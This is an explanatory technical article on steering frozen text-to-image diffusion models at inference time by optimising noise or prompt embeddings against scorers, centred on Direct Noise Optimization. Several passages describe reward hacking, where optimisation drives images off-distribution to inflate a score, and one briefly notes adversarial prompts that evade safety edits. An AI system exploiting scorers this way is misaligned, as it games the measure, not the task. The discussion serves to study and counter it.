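# Steering generative models at inference time by optimising prompts and sampling noise

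## How a prompt and random noise become an image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes a picture from a written description by gradually removing noise from an array of random numbers. Developers who want safer or more attractive pictures usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Since about 2023, a growing group of researchers has instead left the weights unchanged and searched for better inputs for each request, either a slightly altered numerical version of the prompt or different random noise. A separate program, called the scorer, rates each picture for safety or for how much people would like it, and the search stops when the rating is good enough or time runs out.

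### From noise to picture

During training, a program takes a real image $x_0$, draws an array $\epsilon$ of Gaussian random numbers and mixes the two:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last step $T$, so $x_T$ is practically pure noise. The network $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, predicts the noise $\epsilon$ from $x_t$ and $t$. Training reduces the squared error of that prediction.

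Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the procedure that calls the network step by step, starts from an array $x_T$ of fresh random numbers, the initial noise, and works down to a finished image $x_0$. A common choice is DDIM, which Song, Meng and Ermon introduced in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020). At each step the network predicts the noise, $\hat\epsilon_t$, and the sampler removes it to get a guess at the clean image:

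$$\hat x_0=\frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Early guesses are blurry, so the sampler does not stop there. It mixes the guess with noise again, at a slightly lower level than before:

$$x_{t-1}=\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\;\hat x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\hat\epsilon_t+\sigma_t z_t$$

The terms on the right are the predicted clean image, the predicted noise and some fresh Gaussian noise $z_t$. How much fresh noise goes in depends on a setting called eta:

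$$\sigma_t=\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha_{t-1}}{1-\alpha_t}}\,\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}$$

Take a single number in the array, with $x_t=1$, $\hat\epsilon_t=0.8$, $\alpha_t=0.25$ and $\alpha_{t-1}=0.36$. The predicted clean value is 0.61. With $\eta=0$ the next value is 1.01, and it will be 1.01 every time. With $\eta=1$ it is 0.86 plus 0.51 times a random draw. So at $\eta=0$ the initial noise $x_T$ alone decides which image comes out for a given prompt, while at $\eta=1$ the result depends on the whole noise trajectory: the initial noise together with the noise that the sampler adds on the way down. (The very last step adds none, because $\alpha_0=1$ makes $\sigma_1$ zero.)

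The choice of $\eta$ also matters for speed. Song and colleagues measured image quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, ten steps gave an FID of 13.4 with $\eta=0$ and 41.1 with $\eta=1$. At a thousand steps the two were nearly level, at 4.0 and 4.7. They also found that with $\eta=0$, the same initial noise produced much the same picture whether the sampler took 20 steps or 1,000, with only the details differing. The initial noise therefore works as a kind of code for the image, which makes it worth searching over.

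Few current models run diffusion directly on pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained an encoder that compresses an image into a much smaller array, the latent, and a decoder that turns a latent back into an image. Diffusion then runs on latents, and the decoder runs once at the end. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that researchers in this field still use as a test bed, makes images of 512 by 512 pixels. According to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, its encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and outputs four channels. The latent and the initial noise therefore each have 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, compared with 786,432 for the pixels. With 50 steps and $\eta=1$, the noise trajectory has about 800,000 numbers.

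### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, the prompt embedding $c$. In Stable Diffusion 1.5 the encoder comes from CLIP, a model that relates images to text and is also one of the scorers discussed later. The embedding enters the network through cross-attention layers. In each layer, every position in the latent produces a query vector, and every vector in the embedding produces a key and a value. The layer then adds a weighted average of the values to each position, with the largest weights on values whose keys best match that position's query. The network receives the prompt only as these vectors, so an optimiser can shift $c$ to a point that corresponds to no actual sentence, and the sampler will still run.

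Cross-attention by itself makes images follow the prompt rather loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the remedy that almost every text-to-image system adopted. During training, the program now and then replaces the text with an empty placeholder (one time in ten for Stable Diffusion 1.5), so that one network learns to predict noise both with and without a prompt. At generation time the sampler asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

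$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the null-text embedding, the embedding of the empty prompt, and $\tilde\epsilon$ replaces $\hat\epsilon_t$ in the DDIM update. With $s=0$ the prompt has no effect. With $s=1$ the formula returns the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and above 1 it goes past that prediction, further from the one made without the prompt. If the predictions for one number are 0.2 without the prompt and 0.3 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95. Raising the scale also makes images for the same prompt more alike, but people seem to accept this. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, logged the choices of users of an image-making web app and found that they usually preferred images made with a scale of 9 to those made with a scale of 3.

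Papers write the scale in two ways, which causes confusion when one compares settings. Ho and Salimans wrote

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+\omega)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\omega\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)$$

which is the same formula with $s=1+\omega$. The 7.5 in the sample code on CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* is a value of $s$ and equals an $\omega$ of 6.5.

### The common problem

Put together, a frozen model is a function. It takes the initial noise, any fresh noise, the prompt embedding and the null-text embedding, and returns an image. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use this to write several methods as one problem. In the notation used here, with $R$ for the scorer and $y$ for the user's prompt,

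$$\max_{u}\;R\big(M_\theta(x_T,\{z_t\},c,\varnothing),\,y\big)$$

where $u$ is whichever input the method is free to change, and $\theta$ stays fixed. If $u$ is the noise, the search runs over the different pictures that the model could have drawn for this prompt. If $u$ is the prompt embedding, the request itself shifts. If it is the null-text embedding, the request stands and the thing that guidance pushes away from moves. The scorer still compares the image with the original $y$, provided that it reads the prompt at all. For safety the sign flips: one minimises a classifier's estimate that the image is unsafe, as Peng, Tang and colleagues do in *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generation via Inference-Time Prompt-Noise Optimization* (2024), where both the prompt embedding and the noise are free.

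Most of the methods solve the problem by gradient ascent. One step goes like this. The sampler makes an image from the current inputs, and the scorer rates it. The program then computes how the rating would change if each number in $u$ moved a little, and shifts every number in the direction that raises the rating:

$$u_{\text{new}}=u+\ell\,\nabla_u R\big(M_\theta(x_T,\{z_t\},c,\varnothing),\,y\big)$$

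The step size $\ell$ is small, and the loop repeats, often with the optimiser Adam in place of this plain rule. (Some papers call the step size $\eta$; it has nothing to do with DDIM's eta.) The expensive part is the gradient. For the initial noise with $\eta=0$, let $J_t$ be the matrix that describes how $x_{t-1}$ changes with $x_t$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_{x_T}R=J_T^\top J_{T-1}^\top\cdots J_1^\top\,\nabla_{x_0}R$$

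and every one of these matrices requires differentiating the network. Guidance calls the network twice per step, so a 50-step image means working back through a hundred evaluations. This is backpropagation through the sampler. It needs so much memory that Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, use gradient checkpointing: the program throws away most intermediate results and computes them again when it needs them. It also needs a scorer with a usable gradient. Where there is none, one can estimate the gradient from the ratings of slightly altered inputs, at the cost of more images.

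### The scorers

Everything now hangs on $R$. The same half-dozen scorers recur throughout this literature, and they do not measure the same thing.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches a text. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained without human ratings on 400 million image-text pairs from the web to identify the true pairings. The score is the cosine similarity between the two encodings. The Aesthetic Score does not depend on the prompt. LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets, fitted a linear model on top of CLIP's image features to predict people's ratings of images. The linear model's training data included 250,000 images from a photography contest site, most of them rated from 1 to 10.

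ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 are reward models in the strict sense, because each is a network trained to reproduce people's choices between images for the same prompt. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to rate each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and then to rank the set, which yielded 136,892 comparisons. PickScore was trained on 583,747 examples from users of the Pick-a-Pic app, who wanted the images for themselves. Each example records which of two images the user preferred, or a tie. HPSv2 has the largest dataset of the three, with 798,090 choices that Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) collected from paid annotators for *Human Preference Score v2*. It covers images from nine generators and some real photographs, and ChatGPT was used to remove fashionable style words from the prompts beforehand. Newer scorers exist,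 including *HPSv3* (2025) and several built on large multimodal language models, but most papers still report the 2023 models.

PickScore's training rule shows what such a number means. If two images score $s_1$ and $s_2$, the model's estimate that a person prefers the first is

$$\hat p_1=\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}$$

so a lead of one point amounts to a predicted 73% preference. The scales differ from one scorer to the next. On the HPSv2 test prompts, Zhang and colleagues report these averages for plain, unoptimised images:

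| Model | HPSv2 | PickScore | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 23.5 | 20.7 | 29.0 | 0.02 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 29.7 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 1.11 |

Two generations of progress moved the CLIP score by half a point.

Kirstain and colleagues tested how well several of these scorers predicted held-out choices by users of their app. Some ties counted for half a point, so guessing would get 56.8%. The Aesthetic Score did no better than that, while CLIP got 60.8%, ImageReward 61.1%, the first version of HPS 66.7% and PickScore 70.5%. Human judges got 68.0%, but they were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who could not know what the user had in mind, and PickScore had the advantage of being trained on choices from the same app. Even PickScore got many single comparisons wrong, and it sometimes gave the prettier image a higher score than the one that matched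 the prompt. Optimising hard for such a score can raise it without improving the image, which is called reward hacking.

Papers usually measure safety with Q16, a detector originally built to find images in large datasets that might be offensive, insulting or threatening or might cause anxiety. In *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022) tuned a pair of text prompts for CLIP on photographs that people had rated for morality, 962 of them bad and 712 good. The best version was right 96% of the time in cross-validation on those photographs, none of which came from an image generator. They set the detector to flag too much rather than too little because a person was to check the results, and they warn that what it counts as inappropriate comes from the people who chose and rated the photographs. These limitations also apply when a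 paper uses Q16 to report a fall in the share of unsafe images.

The Aesthetic Score, PickScore, HPSv2 and Q16 are all built on CLIP; only ImageReward is built on another model, BLIP. Researchers often optimise for one scorer and check the result on a second, held-out scorer. This is sensible, but two scorers built on CLIP may well share weaknesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

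### Other ways to the same end

**Fine-tuning on a reward** uses the same scorers but changes $\theta$ instead of the inputs. Reinforcement learning methods such as DDPO and DPOK sample images, score them and make the well-rated ones more likely. Tang and colleagues describe the goal of this family as maximising the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. AlignProp and DRaFT differentiate the reward through the sampler, as above, and carry the gradient on into the weights. ReFL, from the ImageReward paper, differentiates through only one step. Xu and colleagues found that the scores already separated good images from bad by step 30 of 40, so they stop at a random late step, predict the final image from there and differentiate through that prediction alone. A fine-tuned model runs at normal speed, but it needs new training for each new reward and has to generalise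 from its training prompts to those that users will type. Searching over inputs avoids both problems but makes the user wait longer for each image.

**Erasing concepts** also changes the weights, to stop the model from drawing a given thing, such as nudity or a particular artist's style. One method trains the network until its prediction for the unwanted phrase matches its prediction for something harmless. Another computes the edited weights directly from a list of concepts, with no training loop. The edit applies to everyone who uses the model. Peng and colleagues object that the trained variants generalise poorly to new prompts and can harm image quality, and that edited models remain vulnerable to adversarial prompts, which are written to get around safeguards. They are arguing for a competing method, but anyone can test their claim about adversarial prompts.

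**Guidance away from unsafe concepts** leaves the weights alone and costs little. The simplest form is a negative prompt. The user or the operator writes down what should not appear, and its embedding replaces $\varnothing$ in the guidance formula, so that every step pushes away from "blood, nudity" instead of from the empty prompt. Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and Kersting developed with colleagues after Q16, keeps the empty prompt and adds a third prediction, for a text $c_u$ that lists unsafe concepts:

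$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)+s\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c_u)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\varnothing))\big]$$

The weight $\mu$ has a separate value for each number in the latent. It is zero wherever the prompt is not leading towards the unsafe concepts, so harmless images should come out almost unchanged. The correction can also start a few steps late to preserve the composition. Neither technique scores the finished image, so neither can detect when the steering was too weak.

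**Best-of-N** generates $N$ images from different noise, scores them, and returns the one with the highest score. It needs no gradients, so any scorer works, and each candidate is an ordinary sample from the model. In Kirstain and colleagues' test, human raters preferred the image chosen by PickScore to the model's plain output 71.4% of the time. The pool also included images generated from prompts with additions such as "award-winning", which may explain part of the gain. Zhang and colleagues used HPSv2 to select from ten Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. The average HPSv2 score rose from 23.5 to 27.5, and ImageReward, which was not used for selection, rose from 0.02 to 0.57. The gains were smaller on Stable Diffusion 3, at 2.4 points for HPSv2 and 0.16 for ImageReward.

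Many papers use this method as a baseline, and any more complex method should beat it with the same amount of compute. Its main weakness is that extra images bring diminishing returns. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 images lies on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 only 2.5, so generating ten times as many images adds just one standard deviation. How reliably the method avoids unsafe images depends on the prompt. If a prompt gives an unsafe image half the time, all ten images will be unsafe in about one in a thousand requests, but if it gives one 90% of the time, as a well-made adversarial prompt might, all ten will be unsafe in 35% of requests.

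## Direct Noise Optimization: changing the noise to raise a score

Best-of-N draws every candidate independently, so a good score for one image doesn't help improve the next. Direct Noise Optimization (DNO) keeps a single draw of random numbers and adjusts it by gradient ascent until the resulting image scores well. Tang, Peng and colleagues presented it in May 2024 in *Tuning-Free Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*. The final version was published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025, with "Inference-Time" replacing "Tuning-Free" in the title. Much of the later work covered here borrows from DNO or tries to fix its problems.

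The basic idea was already a year old. Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, introduced DOODL, which optimises the initial noise of Stable Diffusion. They estimated that plain backpropagation through 50 steps would take close to a terabyte of memory, so they used an invertible sampler, which can reconstruct each intermediate state from the one after it instead of storing them all. Novack, McAuley and colleagues (2024), in *DITTO*, optimised the initial noise for music with an ordinary sampler and gradient checkpointing, which adds one extra pass through the network per step. They report that this took half the time and half the memory of DOODL. Ben-Hamu, Puny and colleagues (2024), in *D-Flow*, applied the idea to images, audio and molecules, often to fill in missing parts of a picture or recording. Each sample usually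 took 5 to 15 minutes, and up to 40 with large text-to-image models.

All three methods change only the initial noise. Tang and colleagues instead changed the noise at every step. They also proved a result about the average score, identified one way the method fails, and proposed a penalty to counter it.

### The algorithm

For Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 50 DDIM steps, a run goes as follows.

1. Draw the initial noise $x_T$ and the fresh noise $z_T,\dots,z_1$ from a Gaussian distribution. The program draws no further noise for the image itself, so the sampler is now an ordinary deterministic function of these numbers.
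2. Run the sampler with $\eta=1$ and score the finished image.
3. Work backwards from the score through all 50 steps to get the gradient for $x_T$ and for every $z_t$.
4. Add the gradient of the penalty on improbable noise, described below.
5. Let the optimiser Adam move all the noise a little (the learning rate is 0.01), and return to step 2.

Optimising the fresh noise as well adds almost nothing to the cost of a backward pass. The sampler forms $x_{t-1}$ by adding $\sigma_t z_t$ to the other terms, so

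$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial z_t}=\sigma_t\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial x_{t-1}}$$

and the program has to compute the right-hand side anyway on its way back to $x_T$. With checkpointing, a run needed about 15 GB of memory for simple scorers and 20 GB for the preference models, which fits on one large consumer graphics card.

### What the theorem guarantees

Write $z$ for the whole noise trajectory and $h(z)=R(M_\theta(z))$ for the score of the image it produces. Theorem 1 assumes that $h$ is $L$-smooth, which means that its gradient cannot change faster than a fixed rate $L$:

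$$\|\nabla h(z)-\nabla h(z')\|\le L\,\|z-z'\|\quad\text{for all } z,z'$$

Now imagine drawing very many noise trajectories and giving each one $t$ steps of plain gradient ascent with step size $\ell$. Call the resulting distribution of images $p_t$. The theorem compares one step with the next:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}[R]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{p_t}[R]+\Big(\ell-\frac{\ell^2L}{2}\Big)\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla h(z^{(t)})\|^2$$

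The proof uses smoothness, which implies that $h(z')\ge h(z)+\nabla h(z)\cdot(z'-z)-\frac{L}{2}\|z'-z\|^2$. Substituting the gradient step $z'=z+\ell\nabla h(z)$ gives the inequality for one trajectory, and averaging over the random starts gives the theorem. The bracket is positive for $0<\ell<2/L$ and largest at $\ell=1/L$. If $L$ were 100, any positive step size below 0.02 would keep the bracket positive, and 0.01 would give the largest guaranteed increase.

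Progress stops when the gradient vanishes, and Tang and colleagues identify three ways this can happen. The image may have reached a local optimum of the scorer. It may be at the edge of what the model can produce, so that small changes in the noise no longer alter it. Or raising the score may require a change that the noise cannot bring about. Their example is a toy model that generates only points on a horizontal line, paired with a scorer that rewards height.

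The theorem is correct, but it covers only plain gradient ascent, whereas the experiments use Adam, which rescales the step for each number separately. More importantly, it applies only to the average of $R$. Tang and colleagues describe the result as sampling from an improved distribution, where "improved" means that the images score higher on average. If the scorer is a poor measure of quality, the images may get worse even as their average score rises.

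### Why optimise the noise at every step

With $\eta=0$ the optimiser can change 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion 1.5, and with $\eta=1$ it can change about fifty times as many. Tang and colleagues compared the two settings on a toy problem and on the Aesthetic Score, and both times the score rose faster when they optimised the noise at all the steps. They attribute this to finer control. The network alters the effect of a change to $x_T$ at each of the 50 steps before it reaches the image, while a change to the noise of a late step passes through only a few steps and can adjust a detail without disturbing the composition.

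They also offer a formal argument. Any image that the deterministic sampler can make, the random one can make too, if its "random" noise happens to take the right values. With $b_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}$ for short, those values are

$$z_t^{\text{det}}=\frac{b_t-\sqrt{b_t^2-\sigma_t^2}}{\sigma_t}\;\hat\epsilon_t$$

The single-number example from the previous section confirms it. With $\alpha_t=0.25$ and $\alpha_{t-1}=0.36$ the fraction is 0.36, so $\hat\epsilon_t=0.8$ gives $z_t^{\text{det}}=0.29$. Putting 0.29 in place of the random draw turns $0.86+0.51\,z_t$ into 1.01, which is the deterministic result. It follows that

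$$\max_{x_T,\,z_T,\dots,z_1}R\big(M_\theta(x_T,z_T,\dots,z_1)\big)\;\ge\;\max_{x_T}R\big(M_\theta(x_T,z_T^{\text{det}},\dots,z_1^{\text{det}})\big)$$

because the left-hand search includes every candidate on the right.

This is true, but the case for optimising every step still rests on the experiments. The inequality compares the best scores that exist, and a few minutes of gradient ascent finds neither of them. It also does not cover speed, which is what the experiment measured. The maximum on the left runs over all arrays of numbers, including ones that no Gaussian generator would produce, and the deterministic values are among these. The predicted noise $\hat\epsilon_t$ has a spread of roughly 1, so in the example $z_t^{\text{det}}$ has a spread of about 0.36, where real Gaussian noise would have 1. With 50 steps the factor is usually smaller still, since it shrinks as the steps get finer.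 Once the program penalises improbable noise, as DNO does, these values are heavily penalised, so the inequality does not carry over to the problem that DNO solves.

### The black duck that turned white

The method goes wrong because it can set the noise to any numbers. Tang and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 the prompt "black duck" and used the average brightness of the pixels as the scorer. A black duck against a white background would have matched the prompt and scored well, but after 50 gradient steps the duck itself was white.

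The same failure occurs in a second example, where it can be checked exactly. A small diffusion model was trained to generate points on a ring with a radius between 0.8 and 1.2, and the scorer rewarded closeness to the point (1.4, 1.4), which is almost 2 units from the centre. After 1,000 optimisation steps, every generated point had left the ring.

Tang and colleagues call this out-of-distribution reward hacking. They distinguish it from the more familiar kind, in which the image still looks like the model's normal output but scores highly because of a quirk in the scorer. They explain that the network was trained only on Gaussian noise, so its predictions become unreliable if the optimiser moves the noise to values that a Gaussian distribution would practically never produce. The sampler can then generate images that the model would not otherwise make for that prompt.

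In high dimensions, an array of noise can have a high probability density and still practically never be drawn. The density of a Gaussian array is highest when every number is zero, which gives the array a length of 0. But the squares of 16,384 independent standard Gaussian numbers add up to about 16,384, so the length of a drawn array is almost always very near 128. Ben-Hamu and colleagues point out that a penalty based on density would therefore pull the noise towards the wrong place, and they use one based on the distribution of the length. Wallace and colleagues rescale the noise to its original length after each update.

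A test for improbable noise has to check both the noise array's length and whether its numbers depend on each other. Tang and colleagues built an array by drawing a quarter of the numbers and repeating them four times. Its length was about right, but the picture made from it came out badly.

### A penalty on improbable noise

Their test cuts the noise trajectory into $m$ short vectors $z_1,\dots,z_m$ of $k$ numbers each (the subscript now counts pieces and no longer steps). If the noise is Gaussian, the average of these vectors should be close to zero, and their covariance should be close to the identity matrix $I_k$, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The two deviations are

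$$M_1=\Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i\Big\|,\qquad M_2=\Big\|\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_iz_i^\top-I_k\Big\|$$

Standard results on Gaussian vectors limit how often a deviation of a given size $M$ can occur by chance. For the mean,

$$\Pr[M_1>M]\le p_1(M)=\min\Big\{2e^{-mM^2/2k},\,1\Big\}$$

The covariance bound comes from stacking the vectors as the rows of a table with $m$ rows and $k$ columns. Divided by $\sqrt m$, the singular values of such a table (the factors by which it stretches vectors) lie between $1-e$ and $1+e$, where $e=\delta+\sqrt{k/m}$, except with a probability of at most $2e^{-m\delta^2/2}$. Squaring them gives the eigenvalues of the covariance, so $M_2$ is at most $(1+e)^2-1$. Setting this equal to $M$ and solving for $\delta$ yields

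$$\Pr[M_2>M]\le p_2(M)=\min\Big\{2e^{-m\delta^2/2},\,1\Big\},\qquad \delta=\max\big\{\sqrt{1+M}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\big\}$$

Tang and colleagues print "max" where these formulas have the outer "min", as do Peng and colleagues, who reuse the penalty. This must be a mistake. With "max", neither quantity could fall below 1, and a sufficiently improbable array would get exactly 1, the value that should mean "nothing unusual". The plots in the DNO paper also show values close to zero, which the printed formula cannot produce.

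Some numbers show how sharp the test is. Take 50 noise arrays of 16,384 numbers, which makes 819,200, and cut them into pairs, so that $k=2$ and $m=409{,}600$. In true Gaussian noise the average pair has a length of around 0.002. Suppose that the optimiser has pushed it to 0.01:

$$p_1(0.01)=2e^{-409{,}600\times0.0001/4}=2e^{-10.24}\approx0.00007$$

The shift is too small to notice in any single number, but across so many numbers it would almost never arise by chance. (For pairs, the exact probability is about one in a billion. The bound is loose, but it can only overstate the probability.) Below a length of 0.0026, the bound equals 1 and the penalty has no effect on the noise.

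The all-zero array shows why both tests are necessary. Its mean is exactly zero, so it passes the first test perfectly, with $M_1=0$ and $p_1=1$. But its covariance is a matrix of zeros, which differs from the identity by $M_2=1$. Then $\delta=\sqrt2-1-0.002=0.412$ and $p_2$ is about $2e^{-34{,}764}$, so it fails the second. Tang and colleagues tried this array on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with the black duck prompt and got an image in which nothing was recognisable.

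The same calculation applies to the noise that reproduces deterministic sampling. If the 49 arrays of fresh noise that affect the image have a spread of 0.36, $M_2$ is about 0.85 and the logarithm of $p_2$ is around −26,000. Even a small weight on that logarithm would outweigh any gain in the Aesthetic Score, which is usually between 5 and 9.

Cutting the array in one fixed way could miss dependencies between numbers that happen to fall in different pairs. Gaussian noise remains Gaussian if one shuffles it, so Tang and colleagues apply the tests to many random shufflings $\Pi z$. The full problem is then

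$$\max_z\;R(M_\theta(z))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_\Pi\big[\log p_1(M_1(\Pi z))+\log p_2(M_2(\Pi z))\big]$$

with 100 new shufflings at each gradient step. For monitoring they use a stricter number, $P(z)$, the smallest of all the $p_1$ and $p_2$ values over 100 shufflings. They found pairs a good default. Single numbers ($k=1$) cannot reveal dependence between numbers, and vectors of 100 did worse as well, presumably because fewer of them make the bounds less precise.

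Shuffling can hide patterns in the noise, a drawback that the paper does not discuss. In a checkerboard of +1 and −1, for example, each number determines its neighbours, but after a random shuffle the pairs look like pairs of coin flips, with a mean near zero and a covariance near the identity. Both bounds therefore stay at or near 1, even though the checkerboard is clearly not random noise.

### Does the penalty work?

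Tang and colleagues designed their main experiment to provoke the failure. They asked for a black animal while rewarding brightness, or for a white animal while rewarding darkness, and averaged the results over 1,000 random seeds. They measured how well the images still fitted the prompt with the CLIP score and a second image-text matching score from a multimodal language model. With the penalty at $\gamma=1$, the reward rose slightly more slowly, and both matching scores stayed clearly higher throughout the run. The agreement between the two scores gives the result some support, because the second scorer is not simply another version of the Aesthetic Score or PickScore.

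They also compared single images with nearly the same reward. For the prompts "black rabbit" and "white chicken", the penalised run was more likely to keep the animal's colour and brighten or darken the background instead. Stable Diffusion does not normally produce an entirely black or white background from a prompt alone, and the known fix was to fine-tune the model with a different kind of training noise.

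In the black duck run without the penalty, $P(z)$ fell to nearly zero around step 20, just as the duck began to look blue. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation in one run. The controlled comparison over 1,000 seeds is better evidence that keeping the noise Gaussian helps, though it does not show that Gaussian-looking noise is sufficient. A white duck is an ordinary picture that is wrong only because of the prompt, but the penalty is computed without the prompt or the image. Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) build their method on this objection in *MIRA*.

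The effect is weaker with scorers trained on human ratings. Tang and colleagues optimised the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore in turn, using the other two as held-out scorers. Even without the penalty, $P(z)$ fell much more slowly than it did for brightness. They suggest that the Aesthetic Score is already lower for images that look wrong, so there is less to gain from leaving the distribution. With $\gamma=0.1$, the Aesthetic Score rose about as fast as it did without the penalty, and HPSv2 and PickScore no longer declined. This is a weak test, because the target score rose steeply and all three scorers are built on CLIP. On the target scores themselves, DNO came close to the best fine-tuned models but took minutes per image.

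The user must also choose the weight $\gamma$. A higher value protects the image better but slows the search, and Tang and colleagues recommend tuning it on a few samples for different scorers and prompts. This tuning makes the method somewhat less convenient, since its main appeal is that it works with any scorer and any prompt without adjustment.

Two later papers from one research group tested the penalty, under the name PRNO, against alternatives. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025) started from noise with a checkerboard pattern and used each penalty to try to turn it back into Gaussian noise. Penalties on length alone left the pattern in place after 10,000 steps. DNO's penalty did better but left visible structure in the noise and unnatural textures in the picture. Their own penalty, which works on the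 frequencies in the array, removed the pattern in about a fiftieth of the time. It also shuffles the numbers first, so the blind spot described above cannot fully explain why DNO's penalty did worse.

Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, went further and dropped the penalty altogether. At each step their program replaces the gradient with the nearest array that has the statistics of Gaussian noise and does the same to the noise itself. They used FLUX-schnell, a newer model that can make an image in a single step, and gave every method 200 iterations, which took about four minutes. They compared runs in which PickScore, the held-out scorer, had not got noticeably worse:

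| Method | Aesthetic Score | PickScore (held out) |
|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 5.99 | 0.219 |
| Penalty on length only | 7.06 | 0.219 |
| DNO's penalty | 7.02 | 0.218 |
| Projected gradient | 8.91 | 0.220 |

DNO's penalty did no better here than the much simpler penalty on length. The paper reporting this comparison also introduced the winning method, though it tried a range of weights for the other methods and reports that none closed the gap. The comparison also leaves out half of DNO, because a one-step generator has no fresh noise to optimise. Still, the underlying objection is hard to answer, because a penalty of finite weight only discourages improbable noise, and a large enough gain in score can outweigh it. *NoiseTilt* (2026) likewise classes DNO's regulariser as a soft constraint that cannot guarantee Gaussian noise.

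### Scorers without gradients

So far the scorer has been a differentiable formula or network, but many scorers can't be differentiated. Tang and colleagues mention the size of an image file after JPEG compression, and commercial models that return a score over the internet but no gradient. They compared three ways to estimate the missing gradient from scores alone.

The simplest treats the sampler and the scorer together as one black box. The program adds a little random noise $\mu\xi$ to $z$, generates a new image, notes how much the score has changed and moves in the directions that helped:

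$$\hat g=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(R(M_\theta(z+\mu\xi))-R(M_\theta(z)))\,\xi\big]$$

This needs no gradients, but it is very inefficient. With 819,200 numbers and 16 random trials per step, only about 0.4% of the estimate's length typically lies along the true gradient, and the rest is random error.

Both of the other methods exploit the fact that only the scorer is a black box. The program can still differentiate the sampler, so it has to estimate only how the score depends on the finished image $x$. Hybrid-1 does this by adding random noise to the image:

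$$H_1=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(R(x+\mu\xi)-R(x))\,\xi\big]$$

It then carries $H_1$ back through the sampler in place of the true gradient. The trouble is that $x+\mu\xi$ is a picture covered in fine static, and a scorer trained on clean images may respond to it in meaningless ways. Hybrid-2 therefore perturbs the noise trajectory and lets the model generate a proper image each time:

$$H_2=\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[(R(M_\theta(z+\mu\xi))-R(x))\,(M_\theta(z+\mu\xi)-x)\big]$$

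It weights the difference between each new image and the old one by the change in score, then carries the result back through the sampler as before.

Tang and colleagues tested all three methods on JPEG file size and on the Aesthetic Score, which they treated as if its gradient were unavailable. They gave the black-box method 16 trials per step, Hybrid-1 eight and Hybrid-2 four, so that each step took about the same time. Hybrid-2 improved both scores fastest and reached the highest final values, while the black-box method was the slowest. Hybrid-1 did poorly on the Aesthetic Score, which supports the explanation about static. These runs left out the penalty on improbable noise, so they show how fast each method raises the score but not how it affects the pictures.

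There is probably a second reason for Hybrid-2's success. The paper states that $H_2$ is approximately a constant multiple of the true gradient $\nabla R$. That is not quite right. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how the image changes with the noise. For a small $\mu$, the change in the image is $\mu J\xi$ and the change in the score is $\mu\,\nabla R\cdot J\xi$, so averaging over $\xi$ gives

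$$H_2\approx\mu^2\,JJ^\top\nabla R$$

The factor $JJ^\top$ shrinks the parts of the gradient that changing the noise can hardly produce and strengthens those that it can produce easily. To first order, a small step along this filtered gradient cannot lower the score. Ben-Hamu and colleagues found the same factor when they worked out how optimising the initial noise moves an image, and they argue that it keeps the image close to realistic data. Hybrid-2 therefore applies this filter once in the estimate and again when it carries the estimate back to the noise.

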